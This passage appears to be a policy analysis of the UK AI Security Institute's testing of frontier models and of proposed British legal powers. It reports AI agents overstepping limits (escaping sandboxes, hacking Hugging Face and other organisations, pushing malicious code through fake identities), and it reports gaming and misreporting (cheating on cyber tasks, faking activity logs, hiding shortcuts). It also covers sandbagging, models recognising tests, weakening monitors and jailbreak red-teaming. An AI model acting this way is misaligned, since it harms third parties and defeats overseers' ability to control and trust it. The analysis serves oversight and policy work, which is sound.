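For ten runs, the limit is 1 − 0.741, or about 26 per cent. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts on average could still fail all ten by chance. With 100 runs, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. For larger tests it is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs.

An attacker does not need a high success rate. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

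1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A ten-run test would miss that ability about 35 per cent of the time. At $85 a run, roughly what AISI paid for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker could buy ten tries for $850. A real company might close the gap after the first failed try, so the tries would not be fully independent, but an attacker can also spread them over ten companies.

The successes also have wide margins of error, for the same reason. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate in each case.

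| Model | Cyber range | Successful runs | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| GPT-5.5, first test | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
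| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78 to 100 per cent |

The newer Mythos had twice as many successes as the older one on The Last Ones. This is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more believable. Luck is unlikely to explain the twelve successes in twelve attempts on Zero Energy, though that result covers only one network.

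The need for people to examine the logs limits larger tests more than money does. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, and AISI could run many copies at once. These calculations also cover only random variation between runs. If the same badly chosen tool caused a hundred failures, the result would look convincing but would be very weak evidence of what the model can do.

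### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI used the same kinds of test to measure the gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with a closed one that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and AISI's cyber ranges.

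GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than it, on the short tasks but did worse on the range. Open models may be better at isolated skills than at sustaining a long attack. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

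Open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards made it refuse only occasionally, and the testers easily got past those refusals. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The gap gives defenders time to prepare. If it stayed the same, an open model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming the gap would hold, because its comparison covered the period before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. Open developers might take longer to repeat such a jump. The estimate also covers only hacking, not how far open models trail in biology.

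### Biology, chemistry and uplift

In biology and chemistry, AISI cannot let a model carry out a whole attack, so it uses substitute tests. The simplest is a set of questions. Many are open-ended, because a person planning an experiment has no list of answers to choose from, so graders need a detailed marking scheme. AISI sets a baseline by putting the same questions to people with doctorates in the field. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first reached this baseline in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60 per cent by late 2025. On questions about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong, models did up to 90 per cent better than the experts.

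These scores do not show whether a novice could use a model's knowledge, a question that uplift trials partly address. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups and give both the same task, which is either harmless or a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. One group can use an AI model, while the other has only ordinary resources such as the internet. Uplift is the difference in performance between the groups.

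Suppose three of 60 people succeed without a model and nine of 60 succeed with one. The model appears to have raised the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent, but a gap at least that large would arise about one time in eight even if the model made no difference. Researchers would need several hundred participants to measure such an effect with confidence, which is expensive when each one needs supervision in a laboratory.

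AISI's most worrying result comes from a written exercise in which novices with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Such a plan is a real step towards a weapon, though people may still fail to carry it out. Trials like this also take far longer than the time available for testing before a release. By the time the results are in, the developer may have replaced the model, so a government has to extrapolate from the old model to the new one.

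### Attacking the safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model could help an attacker do if it had no safeguards. AISI's red team, whose members act as attackers, then tests the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks. The most serious is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all harmful requests of a given type. An attacker who finds one doesn't have to start again with each new request.

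AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so it measures how much effort they take to find rather than giving a pass or fail mark. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The red team took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, some 40 times as long. The extra time would discourage a casual attacker, but a determined group could spend seven hours, and once someone has found a jailbreak, they can share it with people who lack the skill to find their own.

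The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is trying. AISI's experts may be faster than most criminals, and developers sometimes tell them how the defences work, which a criminal would have to discover. But a large online community has far more time than a small government team. It is encouraging if a red team finds nothing in 40 hours, but it might have found a jailbreak with more time.

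### Testing for loss of control

Tests for loss of control have to separate what a model is able to do from what it tends to do. RepliBench, which AISI researchers published in 2025, measures ability. It breaks self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, into smaller tasks such as obtaining computing power and staying in operation afterwards. The best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a success rate of only 7 per cent per attempt is enough to meet that standard, and a model would have to complete many of the tasks in sequence to replicate in practice.

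Tendencies are harder to test, because the model has to be free to misbehave without anyone asking it to. Researchers give it an ordinary assignment, leave open a forbidden way of finishing it, and see what it does. They also study how well people could detect misbehavior. Developers often monitor a model with a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-deployment testing, that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If that continues, the evidence from these tests will become less reliable just as agents become more capable.

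### Why a model may score too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for underestimating a model's capabilities. A model may fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tool or stopped it too early. AISI may have only days or weeks to test a model before its release, whereas attackers have months afterwards to find a better set-up. Time is especially short for slower models. Ten consecutive runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy would take almost 18 days at its median speed. Parallel runs are quicker, but if the testers then notice a flaw in their set-up, they have to start again.

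A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which can make tests of its tendencies very misleading. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of real assignments, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see violations in only 1 per cent of runs. They would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation, compared with 59 if the model never recognised a test.

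Capability tests are less affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because it can still try its hardest. The danger is that it will sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sandbag when told to, but AISI had not detected any doing so unprompted. This is only moderately reassuring, because in a 2025 exercise called *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained some models to hide their abilities and a second team could not reliably identify them. Further training on the tasks was the best way to reveal the hidden abilities, but outside testers often lack the access to do that.

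### Models that cheat

Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction, making a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it examined, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, had tried to cheat on its cyber tasks. It defined cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rates over 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

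The difference between those two models is probably real, while the gaps among the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance. AISI suspected that training methods had much to do with the behaviour, and did not treat it as proof that a model intends to deceive. When testers asked afterwards, the models acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese-language account of the findings by 茄子 (2026), reports that reading the models' reasoning did not catch every case either. Because neither method is reliable enough, AISI's staff check the records by hand before they publish a result. If each record takes 15 minutes, one reviewer needs about three working weeks to check 475 of them.

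Without such checks the scores could be badly wrong. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Strict instructions reduced the cheating but did not end it. The numbers are higher than AISI's partly because the tasks and definitions differ, so they can't be used to estimate how much AISI's own scores might have been inflated.

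Cheating is also evidence about control, since a model that ignores the limits of a test may ignore other limits. In one AISI run, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it contacted outside internet services and triggered a security alert, though it did no damage. A more serious case followed in August, when agents took unauthorised actions online during an AISI evaluation (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a later report, in December, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat. Testers will want to confirm this from the models' actions, because a model that had only become better at hiding its shortcuts could also appear to cheat less.

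### What the results can change

A genuine success in a test shows that a model has a capability. The Zero Energy runs, for example, showed that frontier models do not need a planted weakness to take over a simulated network. A model that fails might have succeeded with more attempts, better tools or a different task, so no set of tests can certify a model as safe. At most, a government can say that competent people looked for certain dangers with a certain amount of effort and did not find them. Ministers, rather than testers, should decide whether that is enough, given how bad the danger would be.

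AISI's findings have led developers to change their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said that AISI's testers had submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response. Anthropic said the same year that work with AISI and its American counterpart had led it to restructure part of its defences. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing, fixes for what the testers find, and later checks that the old attacks no longer work.

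These are all repairs to safeguards, which developers have their own reasons to want. There is no clear public case of AISI's findings stopping or delaying a release against a developer's wishes. A private warning may have done so, but confidentiality would hide it.

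## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In the two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself became public. All the agents had acted against real people or computer systems during tests, and some of the models involved had never been on sale.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test itself, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. For the test, it switched off the filters that its public products use to block hacking. It also blocked the agents from the internet, except through an internal service that fetched software packages for them. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had exploited an unknown flaw in that service, got online and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they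 ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other online services.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on OpenAI's network on 19 July led its staff to connect the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not name those authorities.

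There had been warnings for weeks before the alert, though disclosure came quickly, two days after it. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to a training run in May. An agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break through the package service to reach them. Other agents began leaving each other notes there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time.

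On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

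Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. It also brought in two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a contractor for Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on the message board.

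### Anthropic, Meta and the Australian case

On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet even though its instructions described a simulation without internet access.

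A fourth incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search missed it and that staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic published that account on 9 September, more than seven months after the incident. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and notified everyone affected. It is unclear whether Anthropic told a government. Most of the delay occurred before Anthropic noticed the incident, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten that period.

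Meta's case is much less well documented. Press reports on 5 August said one of its models had hacked another company during testing. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) groups it with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It remains unclear how Meta discovered the hack and which authority it told.

On 23 September, CNN reported on a hack in Australia by an OpenAI agent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites it as an example of agents "hacking governments". Seven weeks later the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published voluntary guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

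### AISI's own incident

AISI's case is more awkward for governments, because the tester was a public body whose job is to find such dangers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

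In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

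The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions as affecting real people and organisations. Both accounts can be true, because dealing with fake contributors takes a maintainer's time even when the attack fails. AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

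AISI found out on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, so some of the activity had gone on for up to three days. Within an hour of the alert, staff ended every run and isolated the machines. They notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a summary on Bruce Schneier's blog, adds that AISI brought in both the NCSC and the British government's cyber coordination centre, as well as AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI published its report on 4 August.

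These agents had open internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out to get online. No one had told them what they must not do there. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

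Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gives better evidence about the behaviour. It rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. These findings make it harder to excuse the July incident on the grounds that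 the model thought it was playing a game.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that it had made three changes, with help from the NCSC:

- Tighter internet access: staff now have to justify connecting an agent to the internet, where previously cyber ranges allowed it by default.
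- Real-time monitoring: new systems watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Redesigned evaluations: testers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

AISI called these changes a first phase and resumed most of its testing. It will have to keep revisiting the balance between containment and realistic testing, because a real attacker can use the whole internet and an agent with restricted access may look less capable than it is. Better containment also does not change the models themselves. Three days before the update, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

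### Who could have demanded a report or ordered a halt

A law that takes effect when a company releases or sells a model would not have applied in these cases. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the version being tested, which had its filters turned off, was not.

Neither Britain nor the American federal government had a reporting duty to invoke. In early August the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

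California came closest to requiring developers to report these incidents. Since January, its law has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition, which New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet.

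They were writing in July, when few facts were available. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, which makes the deception condition much easier to satisfy. The link to catastrophic risk is still debatable, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise that no report was due. That is a bad result, given that a report requires little more than a date and a short summary. California does have one rule that applies before release: large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could help an agency follow a slow trend, but they are of little use in a week like that of 5 July.

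Anyone who could have ordered a halt is even harder to find. The police could have investigated a computer crime, and Hugging Face could have gone to court, but neither knew who was responsible until 20 July. In practice the testers decided for themselves whether to stop. OpenAI's on-call staff let their test continue in June, while AISI's stopped theirs within an hour. OpenAI also chose to shut down the research model. Fortune (2026) reports that it later chose to pause some internal work on its next model, Astra.

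Whether a reporting duty would have helped depends mostly on what triggers it. Around 26 May, OpenAI staff noticed that an agent had got online without permission. If a law had required developers to report such access within California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the trigger had been the loss of administrator control found on 5 July, the report would have been due by 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A duty triggered only by serious harm would have given no warning. Even the early report would have achieved little unless it went to an agency with staff who could understand it and the authority to order a pause.

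### Is testing the hazard?

There is a good case for treating these tests as dangerous work that needs its own rules. Testers take a model that is good at hacking, remove its safeguards and tell it to attack. OpenAI concluded that the protections on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, so the test was riskier than ordinary use. Requiring testers to give notice of high-risk cyber tests, as British laboratories already must for some work with pathogens, would be a modest step. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts the technical part of this argument, that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

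A rule that covered only safety tests would be too narrow. OpenAI's problems began with a spreadsheet in a training run, and agents had got online weeks before the ExploitGym runs that led to the Hugging Face incident. Each case involved a capable agent in weak containment, which can occur wherever a company uses its own models.

Others see the incidents as proof that testing works. Irregular argued that they demonstrate "the need for rigorous testing", in a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Irregular sells such tests, but without them people might have first met this behaviour in a product with millions of users. Still, AISI was measuring hacking ability in July and found the deception by accident, through general network monitoring. Its researchers later reproduced the behaviour in a simulation,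 which suggests they could have learned much of this without exposing strangers to it.

The companies deserve credit for their disclosures too. OpenAI's technical report documents weeks of the company's own mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that the disclosure was a stunt to show off the models' power. But companies can choose not to disclose. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and Meta's case emerged within weeks. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that volunteers information also attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. They suggest a short initial notice with details to follow, confidential handling, and reports on the most capable unreleased models as well as released ones. A duty to report on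 these terms would probably encourage testing more than it deterred it, provided companies could not avoid reporting by looking less hard for failures. OpenAI now wants a stronger law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

AISI has been more cautious. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that risks now emerge during development, but said the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Any law would also have to cover testers, because in AISI's own incident a government body ran the test and opened the connection to the internet, using models supplied by Anthropic and OpenAI.

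## Britain's voluntary access to models and its move to add legal powers

AISI had those models in July because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to supply them. In September 2026, the supply of new models faltered because of a request from the American government. The following month, ministers tried to add legal powers over AI to a cyber security bill that had already passed the Commons.

### Promises and memoranda

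In June 2023, five months before Britain launched AISI, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit that November, more companies agreed to support independent testing. Companies provided access gradually. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024, and later that year AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

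Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies in 2025. These documents record what both sides intend to do, such as sharing technical information and working together on safeguards, but a court would not enforce them. AISI has no legal recourse if a developer shortens the testing period, supplies a more restricted version of a model or sends nothing.

The voluntary arrangement usually suits both sides. The developer gets free testing from people who are good at breaking models, and some goodwill from a government that may regulate it later. AISI's testers get help from the company's engineers, who explain how a system works. That help would be hard to compel. AISI would need cooperation even if it had legal powers, because a hostile company could comply with an access order and still waste most of the time available.

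The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly faces some bad publicity. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In a letter coordinated by PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier development, over 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking these commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google kept the model on sale.

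### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic was the first to hold a model back. When it announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. AISI did not get a copy. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged this.

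On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September.

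A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that the companies were American. The first reason is serious, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives whoever has it a head start, and a government will want to repair its own systems before more people have the model. But this is an argument for a short delay, and AISI could have used that time to help find the flaws. The second reason has no time limit, because the companies will remain American.

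The official also said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not previously stopped AISI from testing models before release, since it had tested several earlier American ones. The US government had taken stronger action earlier in 2026, when, Bloomberg reported, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

On 12 October, 17 days after the British official's confirmation, the AI minister told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, attributed this to several weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access", including talks at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI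 and Anthropic. He did not mention Mythos 5.1 or say what Britain had agreed to in return.

AISI's access to OpenAI's models clearly recovered. It ran its Zero Energy tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, which only OpenAI could have supplied.

Seventeen days is quick for a negotiation between governments, but long for a testing schedule that allows only days or weeks for each model. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were released before the dispute became public, so if AISI had not already tested them, any later agreement came too late for testing before release. Britain probably lost less cyber testing than it appeared to, because AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for most of September. It lost more testing in biology and safeguards, which the pause did not cover.

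The episode also raised a different concern about the voluntary system. Its defenders had mostly worried that a company might refuse access. In September, both companies were apparently willing to supply their models, but a third party with more influence over them asked them not to.

### What the cyber bill already covered

Pressure for new powers had been growing before the American request. On 7 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. A dedicated AI bill would have taken a year or more, so ministers decided to use the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which was already in the Lords.

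The bill amends regulations from 2018. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, those rules cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing providers. These companies must manage the security of their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator. Each sector has its own regulator, another case of sectoral regulation.

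The government's original version of the bill, introduced in November 2025, did not specifically address frontier models. It brought new services under regulation, including large data centres and companies that run other firms' IT. It expanded incident reporting, requiring a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. It also let ministers issue directions on national security grounds and let regulators designate "critical suppliers", according to a committee debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*.

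In an amendment list that the UK Parliament published in August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services covered, to find out whether the bill applied to large language models and chatbots. She also proposed that a small provider should lose its exemption if AISI or the data protection regulator judged its service a risk to public safety. The second change would have given AISI its first statutory role, though a modest one. It could have decided whether a small provider was regulated, but it would have had no power to enter premises, test services or stop them.

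On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed loss of control among the risks that hospitals and utilities needed protection from, and said the government would look at how companies could report near misses as well as actual harm. In the same release, Narayan advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to order them to comply.

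### The clause of 19 October

A week later ministers tabled their amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents occur and preventing them from recurring. A related commitment restricted sharing information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The alliance includes the United States, so British regulators could still pass what they learn to American testers.

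The most detailed public description of the powers comes from a critic. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would put few limits on when officials could inspect an AI company, run tests on its systems or order it to carry out tests itself. A company that refused could face sanctions, wherever it was based.

A developer could come under the clause as a critical supplier. In the bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a company if it meets four conditions:

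- It supplies goods or services directly to an essential service, or to a regulated digital or IT provider.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service.
- The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the country.

An electricity distributor might pay a developer for an AI agent that reads fault reports and sends switching instructions to the control room through the developer's servers. If hackers took over those servers, or the agent ignored its instructions, homes could lose power. The developer would meet all four conditions. If the distributor used the same model only to draft letters to customers, a failure would be embarrassing but would not cut off power, so the developer would not meet the third condition.

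Being small would not exempt the developer. Narayan told MPs in February that company size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that the critical supplier rules could therefore cover smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

Open-weight models are harder to cover. If the distributor downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may not know that the distributor exists, and no failure in the developer's own systems can affect the power supply. Smith still expects that both the model and its developer could fall within scope. Including them would seem to require a looser test than the original four conditions, and would be of limited use against a developer with no presence in Britain. The regulator could achieve more by telling the distributor not to use the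 model.

The clause would give Britain its first legal power to make a frontier developer test a model. But if designation depends on a British service using the model, the power would apply only once the model was in use. The OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face hack had no customers. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so no British hospital or utility could have depended on it, and the clause would not have helped AISI obtain it in September. Ministers have also presented the changes as a response to cyber attacks and loss of control. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen would not disrupt anyone's computer network, and the British government would probably still have no power to hold back its release.

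### What Parliament has left to decide

The clause appeared when the bill had reached the last stage at which peers could make substantial amendments. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the final Commons debate four months earlier, on 16 June. A clause that the Lords add must go back to the Commons, where MPs can accept, change or reject it, usually after a short debate. The bill then needs royal assent.

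Even after royal assent, the AI powers would have very little effect until ministers used them to make regulations, known as secondary legislation. The government plans to consult industry before writing these. The regulations would have to settle most of what a developer wants to know, such as how dependent on a model a hospital must be before the rules apply, which tests count, who runs them, and what qualifies as a near miss. Parliament can normally approve or reject such regulations but cannot amend them.

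In February, before the bill mentioned AI, an MP on the bill committee had already complained that it was very difficult to scrutinise a law whose substance lay mostly in future regulations, and gave the critical supplier rules as the example. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records the question of how a designated business could know what it needed to do. PauseAI UK made a similar point, telling the committee that the bill let regulators designate critical suppliers without setting any baseline duties for them.

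### Should AISI enforce as well as test?

The cyber bill would mostly work through existing sector regulators. Parliament could go further by giving AISI statutory powers to demand models and records, and perhaps to stop a release. Or it could leave AISI as a tester and create a separate regulator with the power to halt a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new regulator, partly because many bodies handle some AI harms and none coordinates them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants someone to have the power to stop deployment, but stresses that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament.

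The case for giving the powers to AISI is mainly practical. Most of the people in government who can test a frontier model properly already work there. A new regulator would have to hire from the same small pool, or rely on AISI's reports without being able to judge them. AISI could also act faster, because its testers would not have to prepare a case for another agency. In July, its staff could end their own runs within an hour.

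The case against giving AISI enforcement powers is that developers tell it things they would not tell an enforcer. They explain how their safeguards work and provide versions of their models without those safeguards. If the same staff could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to review every answer first. AISI might get access to more models but learn less about each one. It would also find it awkward to report that its own tests had missed something in a model it had approved.

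People who want the two jobs kept apart often cite aviation and nuclear power, but the precedents are mixed. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why a crash happened, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The investigators do not assign blame, which helps them get honest accounts. To learn about near misses, the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots in 1975 to report their own mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the system, removing names before anyone else sees them.

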